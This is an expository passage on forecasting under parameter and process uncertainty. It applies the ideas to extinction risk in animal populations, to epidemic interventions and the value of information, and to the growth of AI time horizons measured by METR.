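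Ludwig (1996), in *Uncertainty and the Assessment of Extinction Probabilities*, criticised simulations that use a single set of parameter values and called for assessments that cover every plausible combination. The table does this for μ, treating σ as known.

| Horizon | Chance of extinction, μ taken as exact | Chance averaged over beliefs about μ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.009% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 0.14% | 7.0% |
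| 200 years | 0.5% | 16% |
| Ever | 1% | 33% |

At 100 years, parameter uncertainty accounts for 77% of the variance of log population, by the k/(n + k) rule. It multiplies the extinction risk nearly fifty times, far more than one would expect from that share. This is because the extinction threshold is far out in the tail of the forecast, where a modest widening of the range greatly increases the probability of falling below it.

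Dennis and colleagues studied several populations, including the Yellowstone grizzly bear. Hiroshi Hakoyama, an ecologist at Nagano University, has refitted the model to their grizzly series in the documentation for the software package *extr*. The series runs from 44 bears in 1959 to 47 in 1987, and each figure is a running three-year total. The estimate of μ is 0.0024, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.044, and the estimate of σ² is 0.011. The estimated chance of falling to a single bear within 100 years is about 1 in 10,000, with an interval from practically zero to 57%. For a fall to ten bears, the estimate is 9.7%, with an interval from 0.001% to 99%.

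The bear series also shows how much the estimated probability of extinction can depend on the last count. The count in 1983 was 39, below the 44 of 1959, so the estimate of μ was negative and the estimated probability of eventual extinction was 100%. A year later the count was 51. With the same σ², the estimated chance of ever falling to one bear would have dropped to 1.4%.

### Do extinction probabilities mean anything?

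In another paper, "Is it meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction?" (1999), Ludwig warned that models fitted poorly to short records have very wide confidence intervals, and that ignoring them encourages too much optimism. The following year John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a forecast is reliable only over a period 10–20% as long as the record. Forecasting the next century would then require at least 500 years of counts.

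Their rule comes from a short calculation, which Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, set out. When the threshold is far away compared with the accumulated noise, only the first term of the k-year formula matters. The quantity inside Φ contains μ√k/σ, and since μ has a standard error of σ/√n, this has a standard error of √(k/n). If P is the estimated probability, its 95% interval is:

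Φ[Φ⁻¹(P) ± 1.96√(k/n)]

σ drops out, as it did from the parameter share, so the width depends only on P and k/n.

| Estimated chance of extinction | Horizon a fifth of the record | Horizon equal to the record | Horizon five times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19–81% | 2.5–97.5% | 0–100% |
| 10% | 1.5–34% | 0.1–75% | 0–99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.004–1.3% | 0–13% | 0–90% |
| One in a million | 0–0.005% | 0–0.3% | 0–36% |

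In the first row, even though the forecast covers only a fifth as many years as the record, the true probability of extinction could be almost anywhere between 20% and 80% when the estimate is 50%.

Holmes, Sabo and colleagues argued in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting* (2007) that 20 to 30 years of counts are often enough to forecast the risk of decline to a set level, such as a fifth of the present population. They avoided levels so low that individual births and deaths or trouble finding a mate would speed up the decline. They simulated 1,000 records of each length from three models with strong population cycles, and from each record estimated the chance of an 80% decline over the next 50 years. With ten-year records, the estimates ranged from 0 to 1. With 20 or 30 years, the ranges were mostly much narrower, except in long forecasts for a population with no true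 trend, where estimates of the trend, μ, fell well to either side of zero.

They then used 60 real series, 40 of them from populations that conservation agencies list as at risk. They fitted the model to 20 years of counts and compared its forecasts with what happened in the next 10 to 30 years. The share of populations that declined to each level was close to the average forecast. Individual populations with a low estimated risk usually had a low actual risk, but the model tended to underestimate low and moderate risks.

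Ellner had helped to write the original rule and Elizabeth Holmes had led the reply. They wrote the 2008 paper together and found that both sides had been right. The confidence intervals from the real series were almost as wide as the theory predicts for each estimated probability. But few of the estimated probabilities were near the middle of the range, where the intervals are widest, because most of these populations had little process noise. Their median σ was 0.08, whereas the studies with the worst results had typically used 0.3 to 0.7.

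Low noise helps because it makes the outcome, whether extinction or survival, more certain. A population with an estimated μ of −0.1, 25 annual counts and a threshold at one hundredth of its present size will, on trend, cross the threshold in about 46 years. If σ is 0.08, the estimated chance of extinction within 30 years is 0.02%, with an upper limit of 8%. If σ is 0.25, the estimate is 16% and the interval runs from 0.1% to 88%. For extinction within 46 years, the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 100% in both cases. A biologist can therefore say with some confidence that the population with low noise is safe for 30 years, but not whether it will last 46.

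These intervals assume that σ is known. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, tested them in simulations with 2,688 combinations of parameters and record lengths. On average, intervals that should miss the true probability 5% of the time missed it 27% of the time. Hakoyama's method, which allows for error in both μ and σ, missed it 5.3% of the time.

With this method, Hakoyama reaches what looks like the reverse of Fieberg and Ellner's rule. A record of only 10 to 20 years can be enough to show that the risk over the next century is below 10%, provided the true risk is very small. The rules differ because Fieberg and Ellner wanted an accurate estimate of the probability, while Hakoyama seeks only an upper limit. Under the simpler formula, when the record is a fifth as long as the horizon, the estimated risk must be below about one in 100 million for the upper limit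 to stay under 10%.

Hakoyama's main case is the Japanese eel, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as Endangered because its numbers have fallen so much. Harvests of inland eels from 1957 to 2020 imply a μ of −0.059. Yet the estimated chance of extinction within 100 years is about 4 in 100 million, with an upper limit of 0.4%. The eel is still so abundant that, at this rate of decline, it would take more than 200 years to reach the threshold. Hakoyama argues that listing large populations on the basis of decline alone exaggerates their extinction risk and can draw effort away from species in greater danger.

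This low estimate also depends on the eel's growth following the same law for another century. Ellner and Holmes list risks that the model leaves out, including inbreeding, habitat loss, new predators and rare catastrophes. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from any of these would be thousands of times larger than the estimate. The calculation is good evidence that ordinary year-to-year variation will not drive the eel extinct this century, but it can't rule out extinction from other causes.

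The same issue arose over a well-known test of more detailed models. Hakoyama reports that Barry Brook and colleagues compared forecasts for 21 long-studied populations with what happened later, and found a close match. Coulson, Mace and colleagues replied that the choice of populations had biased the result. They argued that forecasts can be accurate only if the data are extensive and reliable and the future resembles the past or changes predictably. They added that catastrophes have probably caused many extinctions, but that estimates of how often catastrophes occur are unreliable.

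Ellner and colleagues made a different objection to Brook's test, that forecasts can be right on average across 21 species and still be very imprecise for each one. Errors in μ for separate species partly cancel in the average, but that doesn't help a manager responsible for one species. An agency that has to choose among many species may still find the estimates useful. According to *Reliability of Absolute and Relative Predictions of Population Persistence Based on Time Series*, ranking populations by risk sometimes works with only ten years of counts, although estimating the risk itself takes several decades. Under some conditions, however, the ranking is consistently backwards.

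### Counting errors mistaken for process noise

If a biologist mistakes counting errors for process noise, the estimate of μ changes little over a long record, but the estimate of σ² is too large. Suppose the population in the 1% example has counting errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, or roughly 10%. The measured variance is then 0.06 instead of 0.04, and the estimated chance of ever reaching the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. With errors of 15%, it rises to 11%.

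Mistaking counting error for process noise can also understate the danger. If μ is −0.1 and σ is 0.08, the chance that a population falls to one hundredth of its initial size within 60 years is 99%. Counting errors of 10% would reduce the estimate to 89%, because the extra noise makes the population seem more likely to avoid that decline by chance. Hakoyama shows that counting error generally makes the outcome look less certain than it is.

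State-space methods can separate the two variances, but Holmes and colleagues found that the Kalman filter often failed to separate them for cyclic populations, even with 20 to 30 years of data. They used a simpler method instead. The variance of recorded growth over k years is kσ² plus a constant for counting error, so they plotted the variance against k and took the slope as σ². Cycles in a population's age structure also add to the constant. This method handled the cycles better, but its estimate of σ² was somewhat biased.

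For the grizzly bears, an estimate of σ² that allows for counting error and short-term correlation is 0.0043, less than half the original estimate. The chance of falling to one bear within 100 years drops from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 billion, and the upper limit on that chance drops from 57% to 2.7%. Growth in one year had a correlation of about −0.5 with growth in the next, the value expected if all the scatter in the record were counting error. But the overlapping three-year totals also create correlations, so counting error may not explain the whole change.

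### Protect now or keep counting?

A manager may not need a precise extinction probability to make a good decision. The population discussed earlier has 30 years of counts, an estimated μ of 0.02 and a σ of 0.2. A protection programme would raise μ permanently by 0.05, but the same money could reduce another species' extinction risk by five percentage points. The programme is worth funding only if it reduces this population's extinction risk over the next 100 years by more than five points. The manager can start it now, or count for ten more years and then decide.

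Ten more years of counts would reduce the standard error of μ only from 0.037 to 0.032, and reducing it to 0.01 would take a 400-year record. The extra counts can still be worth having, as the table shows for two populations that differ only in their distance from the threshold. The gains are in percentage points of extinction risk, minus the five points that the money could achieve elsewhere.

| | 100 times the threshold | 10 times the threshold |
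|---|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years without protection | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| Risk with protection from now on | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Average net gain from protecting now | 1.6 | 13.5 |
| Average net gain from deciding in ten years | 3.4 | 12.6 |

The manager of the larger population should keep counting before deciding whether to protect it. The population is very unlikely to fall to one hundredth of its size in a decade, and there is a 60% chance that after ten years protection will no longer look worth the money. Waiting gives an average net gain of 3.4 points, partly from learning about μ and partly from seeing where process noise has taken the population. If the manager instead found ten more years of old counts, they could decide at once with the same knowledge of μ, but the average net gain would be slightly lower, at 2.9 points. Deciding now would save a decade, but the manager wouldn't see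 whether the population grows or shrinks during it.

The manager of the smaller population should start protection now, even though its risk is harder to estimate. Waiting for ten more years of counts would lead to the same choice about 80% of the time and would leave the population unprotected in the meantime.

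## Epidemic forecasts and the decision to intervene

Forecasters of stock returns and animal populations often treat an estimated growth rate as exact, which leaves out model risk. Epidemiologists tend to leave out process noise. They estimate a range of values for the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, and calculate one smooth curve of future cases for each value. The spread between the curves reflects only parameter uncertainty. Penn, Laydon and colleagues report in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty* (2023) that most frameworks for assessing the risk from infectious diseases consider only this kind of uncertainty.

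### Chance in a branching process

In a branching process, each infected person infects a random number of others, who each do the same in turn. R is the mean of that number and b, the offspring variance, is its variance. If everyone is equally likely to pass on the disease, the number follows a Poisson distribution and b equals R. With superspreading, in which a few people cause most of the infections, b is much larger. For example, an R of 1.5 and a b of 24 fit a standard model in which 76% of infected people infect nobody.

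Starting from C cases, the expected number k generations later is C × R^k. The variance builds up from one generation to the next:

variance next = R² × variance now + b × expected cases now

The first term is earlier luck, which growth has magnified, and the second is new luck. Dividing the variance by the square of the expected number gives the relative variance, which is close to the variance of the logarithm when it is small. Each generation adds b/(R² × expected cases) to it. This is the σ² of the random walk, except that it now shrinks as cases rise, because the luck of many people averages out. Over k generations the sum is:

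relative variance from chance = (b/C) × (1 − R^(−k))/(R(R − 1))

An error in R affects every case in the same direction, so it does not average out. The growth rate μ is the logarithm of R, so a 10% error in R means a v of about 0.01. After k = 5 generations, this error adds k²v, or about 0.25, regardless of the number of cases. The table compares the error's contribution with that of process noise for R = 1.5.

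| Current cases | Expected cases after five generations | Chance, uneven transmission (b = 24) | Chance, Poisson (b = 1.5) | 10% error in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 759 | 0.28 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7,594 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

When transmission is uneven and there are fewer than about 110 cases, chance matters more than the error in R. Above that number, the error in R matters more. With ten cases, there is a 42% chance that the outbreak will have died out by the fifth generation. If it hasn't, it will have about 131 cases on average, so the expected number of 76 describes neither outcome well. According to *Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk*, a key policy question early on is whether the first cases will fade out or start a major outbreak. Policymakers can't answer it from a curve based on R alone.

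The effect of chance also depends on whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. When R is above 1, most of the noise comes from the first few generations, so the relative variance levels off, while the effect of an error in R keeps growing. When R is below 1, each generation has fewer cases than the last and so adds more noise. Starting from 100 cases with equally uneven transmission, the relative variance from chance after five generations is 0.92 if R is 0.8 and 0.28 if R is 1.5.

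Some process noise remains however many people have the disease, because events such as a school holiday or a cold spell change many people's contacts at once. If such events made R vary independently by 10% from one generation to the next, they would add 0.05 to the relative variance over five generations, whether there were ten cases or a million.

The 10% error in the table is also optimistic for a small outbreak. If investigators trace the infections caused by M people, their estimate of R has a standard error of √(b/M). When b is 24, they would need to trace infections from about 1,070 people to get the error down to 10%, so a forecaster with ten cases would need evidence from other outbreaks.

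Suppose instead that R has been constant and the forecaster has data only from the current outbreak. When there are 1,000 current cases, there have been about 2,000 earlier ones. The estimate of R then has a standard error of 7%, which adds 0.13 to the relative variance after five generations, nearly five times as much as chance adds. The offspring variance cancels out of the ratio of these two contributions, as σ² did in the parameter share for a random walk. Leaving out chance is therefore most serious when there are few cases or when R is close to or below 1.

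Forecasters can estimate both R and b without tracing who infected whom. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* fits five branching models to ordinary case counts. Its estimates of how unevenly people transmit are close to those from studies that counted how many people each person infected.

### How much larger past outbreaks could have been

Penn and colleagues used a more realistic branching process in continuous time. Each person is infectious for a random period and infects others at a rate that depends on how long ago they caught the disease and how fast it is spreading in the population. The variance of the number infected has three parts, which come from the length of infectious periods, the number of people each person infects, and the variance carried forward from earlier in the epidemic.

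Past variance contributes to current variance, so variance need not rise and fall with the number of cases. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the second wave was smaller on average but had a larger variance. Most of that variance came from earlier events. Superspreading and parameter uncertainty could not explain it, because Penn and colleagues had used Poisson infections and fixed every parameter.

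They also proved that the variance of new infections always exceeds the mean once the disease has had time to spread beyond the people infected by the first case, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Superspreading widens the range further, but outcomes can vary widely without it. In the simple branching process with R = 1.5 and Poisson infections, starting from one case, the number of new infections after five generations has a standard deviation 1.3 times its mean.

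Penn and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong. They estimated the transmission rate for each day and simulated the outbreak from the start. With the rate at the top of its estimated range throughout, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times the size of the real one. With the rate at the bottom of its range, the worst outcome was about the size of the real outbreak.

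The sixfold figure therefore reflects both chance and a pessimistic view of the parameters. A forecast from day 60 shows the effect of chance more clearly. Penn and colleagues held the transmission rate constant at values between 0.38 and 0.83, all low enough for the outbreak to shrink. Adding chance to the parameter uncertainty made the forecast uncertainty 1.3 times as large. If that ratio compares the widths of the ranges, chance accounted for about 40% of the variance. The range based on parameter uncertainty alone still contained the actual outcome.

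Their other example is COVID-19 in the UK between 31 January and 16 March 2020. They used only what scientists knew at the time, including an R between 2 and 4. With chance included, there could have been more than four times as many deaths. In their simulations, even if transmission had stopped completely on 17 March, deaths among people already infected could have taken the total to 2.5 times the actual number. Parameter uncertainty alone again gave a range that contained the true number of deaths up to 16 March, but greatly understated the uncertainty soon afterwards.

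These results depend on the model, because each epidemic happens only once and nobody can observe how else it might have gone. Penn and colleagues acknowledge that other models would give different amounts of noise, and that nobody yet knows how close any of them comes to the true amount. Their model assumes that people mix evenly and behave independently once infected. Assuming even mixing overstates the noise, because real contact networks limit where a disease can spread, but leaving out cultural and behavioural differences may understate it. They add that chance would matter less if R stayed well above 1, but that this is rare because immunity, caution and control measures tend to bring R back towards 1.

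### What a week's delay costs

Data on R accumulate quickly in an epidemic because every new case adds information. Ten more years of counts barely improved the estimate of an animal population's growth rate, but if cases double every three days, a week provides about five times as many infections to learn from and cuts the standard error of R by more than half. By then there are also about five times as many cases to control, and after two weeks about 25 times as many.

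For COVID-19 in March 2020, every value of R between 2 and 4 implied rapid growth, so a better estimate would not have changed whether to intervene, though it could have changed how strictly. Stopping growth requires cutting transmission by half if R is 2 and by three-quarters if R is 4. A government can often tighten or relax measures after it has started, so it need not wait for a better estimate before intervening.

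The case for waiting is stronger when a measure is expensive and irreversible. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a livestock disease with an R of 1.5 that started on one of 1,000 farms. The authorities could vaccinate only once, on as many farms as they chose, and vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it to the disease. Over 100,000 simulated outbreaks, the average cost was lowest when the authorities waited 40 days.

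Both parts of the uncertainty contributed to this delay. When Thompson and colleagues considered only outbreaks that lasted more than 50 days without control, few of which could be about to fade out, the best delay was 28 days, because waiting let the authorities estimate R and choose a better number of farms to vaccinate. Process noise alone can also be a reason to wait, as it can with an investment whose value changes from day to day. When the authorities knew R exactly, the best delay was still 30 days, because an outbreak from a single farm has about a two-in-three chance of dying out without control in this model.

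The simulated disease also spread slowly. Its parameters imply that cases initially doubled every 14 days, so a week's delay multiplied them by 1.4 rather than by five. Thompson and colleagues assumed that the authorities knew about every infection, and they recognise that withholding treatment raises ethical problems, particularly with human diseases. They add that acting at once would probably be best if the uncertainty would shrink only slowly.

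A fixed delay is crude because each outbreak develops differently, so Thompson and colleagues proposed a method for reconsidering the decision every week. The method draws a value of R from the current posterior and simulates the outbreak up to a possible future vaccination date. It then re-estimates R from the simulated data, uses the new estimate to choose how many farms to vaccinate, and simulates the rest of the outbreak. Repeating this many times gives the expected cost of vaccinating on each date, including the benefit of what the authorities would learn by then. The authorities vaccinate now if no later date has a lower expected cost.

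This method cost less on average than vaccinating after a fixed time or at a fixed number of infected farms, even when those rules used their best thresholds. It also made a major outbreak less likely. However, when costly outbreaks did occur, more of them were very expensive than under the simpler rules, so a government that mainly wants to avoid disasters might prefer a different objective.

### What is worth knowing before choosing a measure

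Authorities usually have several measures to choose from, so the value of information depends on whether the uncertainty affects which one is best and whether they can resolve it in time. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) works this out for foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock. During a large British outbreak in 2001, farmers and officials culled about 7 million animals, and scientists disagreed about how widely to cull.

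Shea and colleagues compared four culling policies under three assumptions about how far the disease spreads between farms. If it spreads as it did in 2001, the best policy is to cull on infected farms, farms exposed to them and all neighbouring farms. This costs £1,162 million in lost livestock, compared with £1,901 million if the neighbours are spared. If the disease mostly travels shorter or longer distances than it did in 2001, sparing the neighbours is cheaper.

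When the three assumptions are equally likely, culling the neighbours has the lowest expected cost, at £541 million. Knowing the true pattern beforehand would reduce this to £480 million, so the information is worth £61 million. Its value falls to £46 million if the 2001 pattern is as likely as the other two combined.

Most of this value is lost if the answer comes late. Shea and colleagues assumed that monitoring would reveal the true pattern after one month and that changing policy would cost nothing. Under these assumptions, the information would save only £20 million with equal weights, and less than £1 million with more weight on the 2001 pattern. With equal weights, culling the neighbours would be better if the first decision were final, but the prospect of learning makes it better to spare them at first and cull them later if necessary.

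The second example, a measles vaccination campaign, shows the same effect. If health workers can change the target age group within about 90 days, they should start with children under five, which is quickest. If finding out who is susceptible takes much longer, they should include children up to ten from the start.

Authorities can avoid delaying their response if they find out what they need to know before an outbreak. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* (Bradbury, Probert and colleagues, 2017) examines how large an area to vaccinate around each farm infected with foot-and-mouth disease. It allows for uncertainty about how well the vaccine works, how soon it takes effect and how many animals vets could vaccinate each day. Resolving all three uncertainties would save £55 million on average, and knowing the daily capacity alone would save 96.6%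 of this. Knowing how soon the vaccine takes effect would save nothing, because it would not change how large an area it is best to vaccinate. Contingency planning can establish daily capacity fairly easily, whereas testing vaccines on livestock is expensive.

The most obvious uncertainty in a forecast may matter little to the decision to intervene. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) reran 37 published models of Ebola, each starting with ten cases in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the average number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887 across the models. Similar disagreements during the 2014 outbreak in West Africa had led to intense debate about whether the models were useful.

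The models agreed much more on what to do. Li and colleagues compared five measures, each of which changed its target by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best in 22 models and among the best two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was among the best two in 33. Finding out which model was right before acting would reduce cases by 11% on average. Knowing only which settings a model should represent separately, such as hospitals and funerals, would provide 82% of this benefit, and knowing only whether the right model projected a large or small outbreak would provide 12%.

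This ranking left out costs, and a 30% change may be much harder to achieve for some measures than for others. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, included costs and found that uncertainty about carrying out the measures would also have affected the choice in 2014.

### Forecasts that include both parts

Researchers can include both parts by simulating many outbreaks, varying the parameters between them and the random events within each one. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues did this in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (2021), using a model of individual people in the Netherlands. They treated the seed of the random number generator, which determines all the chance events in a run, as another uncertain input. They could then calculate how much of the variance in demand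 for intensive care came from the seed and how much from each parameter, as in the law of total variance.

During an epidemic, forecasters also have to update their estimates as new cases arrive. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with a particle filter. The filter keeps thousands of possible histories of the epidemic, each with its own path for R. Every day it extends each history at random, gives more weight to those that fit the newly reported cases, and draws a fresh set of histories in proportion to the weights. Running the filter with many plausible parameter values accounts for parameter uncertainty, and extending the histories beyond the last day of data gives a forecast.

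Steyn and colleagues fitted a simple version, in which the logarithm of R follows a random walk, to New Zealand's first wave of COVID-19 in early 2020. They estimated the walk's standard deviation at 0.24 a day. At that rate, R a week ahead would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, even if the forecaster knew today's value exactly. These future changes are process noise, as they are for a drifting growth rate. The period was unusual because it included the virus's arrival and temporary elimination, so R might drift more slowly at other times.

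The model's 95% ranges contained 97.9% of the daily case counts, but the ranges used data from the same period, so this tests the model's fit and not its forecasts. The simple version also treats the time between one case and the next as known, which leaves out some model risk. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) applies similar methods to separate age groups during omicron waves. It includes parameter uncertainty in the projected case counts, and the forecast ranges widen with the horizon in every group.

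The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a branching process to project a 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*). Each simulation started with one infected person. The modelers kept 500 simulations that had reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and continued them for another 90 days with different proportions of patients in isolation. Some inputs, such as the time from infection to symptoms, varied between simulations but stayed the same within each one, so errors in them could not cancel out within a simulation.

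Assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, isolating 20% of patients gave a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August. Isolating 70% reduced that chance to 1%. The outcome also depended heavily on R, which was uncertain. With 70% in isolation, 20% of the simulations with an above-average R reached 2,000 deaths, while none with a below-average R did.

The projections also show that starting late makes a large outbreak more likely. With 70% of patients in isolation, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was about 6% if there had been 50 deaths when the measures began, but 42% if there had been 200. Mooring and colleagues point out that assuming more deaths at the start is roughly equivalent to intervening later.

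WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, with 2,786 deaths among them. If there were 50 deaths by 24 May and 70% of patients were in isolation, a toll of between 2,000 and 4,000 had only a 7% chance. This doesn't show that isolation fell short, because there may have been more than 50 deaths by 24 May, the confirmed figures may miss some cases, and a higher R or bad luck could have produced the same toll.

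## The growth of AI time horizons

The form of the growth law is the largest unknown in forecasting AI time horizons. Early in an epidemic, forecasters know roughly what kind of curve to expect because each case causes others, but no such mechanism determines how fast AI abilities grow. The record covers only a few years, and several growth laws fit it about equally well, but their forecasts are years apart by the early 2030s.

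### How METR measures growth

METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI systems on tasks that it also gives to people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

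METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. Each AI system then makes several attempts, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots log h against release date for the leading systems and fits a straight line. The slope is μ, and the horizon's doubling time is log 2 divided by μ.

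The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons has fallen by about half. On the original tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) noted when it enlarged the task suite in January 2026. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found faster growth in 2024 and faster still in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put growth at tenfold a year. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

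| Source | Period | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks | 2019–2025 | 7 | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 6.1 | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January–August 2025 | 4.4 | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | To early 2026 | 3.6 | 10 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | To November 2026 | 3.6 | 10 times |

The best public systems had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Two more years of growth would take that to about 290 hours at the original rate and 2,700 hours at the latest rate.

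### Errors in the horizons and the slope

Each horizon has a large measurement error. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) considers the choice of tasks the main source. The suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a different selection could often have doubled or halved a system's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite of January 2026 reduced the upper end of the interval from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

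A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When Barry changed the results of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons describes a similar effect, in which better results on hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon.

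Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a system passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 83% of tasks. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A system's eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little information beyond the first few.

Human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and relied on estimates for the rest. Barry calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

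Errors like these matter much less for the growth rate than for the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 blog post by ErnestScribbler, allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons rose by 28–47% when failed attempts were counted, and a systematic error as large as the difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

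The growth rate is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels when one log horizon is subtracted from another. Such an error only shifts the whole line up or down. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An error that changes with task length would not cancel. For example, the estimated doubling time could be wrong if METR's testers were better at their jobs on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

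Systems also scatter around the trend, because some training runs turn out better than others and companies release models at irregular intervals. This scatter, called process noise, is hard to isolate with measurement errors this large. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, up from about 5. A doubling every 4.3 months would have led to 7.5 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so measurement error alone could explain the difference.

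Fitting a straight line treats all such scatter as temporary. But a new training method could raise the abilities of every later system too, like a permanent shock in a random walk. In that case, the slope is less certain than the fitted line suggests. Testing more systems each month would not make it much more certain, for the same reason that daily share prices don't improve the estimate of μ.

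*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026), a Bayesian reanalysis, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That is about 2.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.23. After five years, the uncertainty in the slope gives the forecast a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings, or about five months of progress. This forecast would be fairly precise if growth were certain to stay exponential.

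### Four curves through the same data

Moss used a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss then let ability follow one of four curves over time.

In the linear version, ability rises in a straight line and horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic version adds a steady acceleration. A power law can bend either way, but these data bend it upwards. The saturating version is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling on ability. All four had similar scores for predicting data left out of the fit, so the record gave little reason to prefer any of them. Their forecasts differ a good deal, as the table shows for two horizons. (Moss includes 125 years as a possible requirement for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.)

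| Curve | One-month horizon: mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

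A time horizon must double 10.6 times to grow from one month to 125 years. This takes 46 months on the linear curve and 25 months on the quadratic curve, whose doubling time averages 2.4 months over that period.

The three-layer variance formula can be applied to these dates, although the published intervals don't separate noise from parameter uncertainty. If the intervals are roughly normal, the standard deviations for the 125-year date are 7 months for the linear curve, 11 for the quadratic and 12.5 for the power law. With equal weights, the average variance within the curves is 111 squared months, and the variance between their mean dates is 180. The total of 291 gives a standard deviation of 17 months around a mean of December 2030. Uncertainty about which curve is right accounts for 62% of the variance.

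The corresponding share for the one-month horizon is 47%. Uncertainty about the curve therefore matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, as in the earlier example of a growth rate that might be rising.

The weights on the candidate curves matter less than which curves are included. Putting 80% of the weight on the linear curve and 10% on each of the others still leaves about 65% of the variance due to the choice of curve. But someone who is sure that growth is accelerating, and undecided only between the quadratic and the power law, would attribute 6% of the variance to that choice. Their forecast would have a mean of March 2030 and a standard deviation of 12 months. It looks more precise only because it leaves out the linear curve, which fits the data about as well.

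This calculation can't include the saturating curve, because that curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, let alone 125 years, and a date that may never come has no finite variance. The probability of reaching a 125-year horizon by a given date can include it. By the end of 2031, that probability is roughly one in six on the linear curve, more than nine in ten on both accelerating curves and close to zero on the saturating curve. With equal weights, the average is about one in two.

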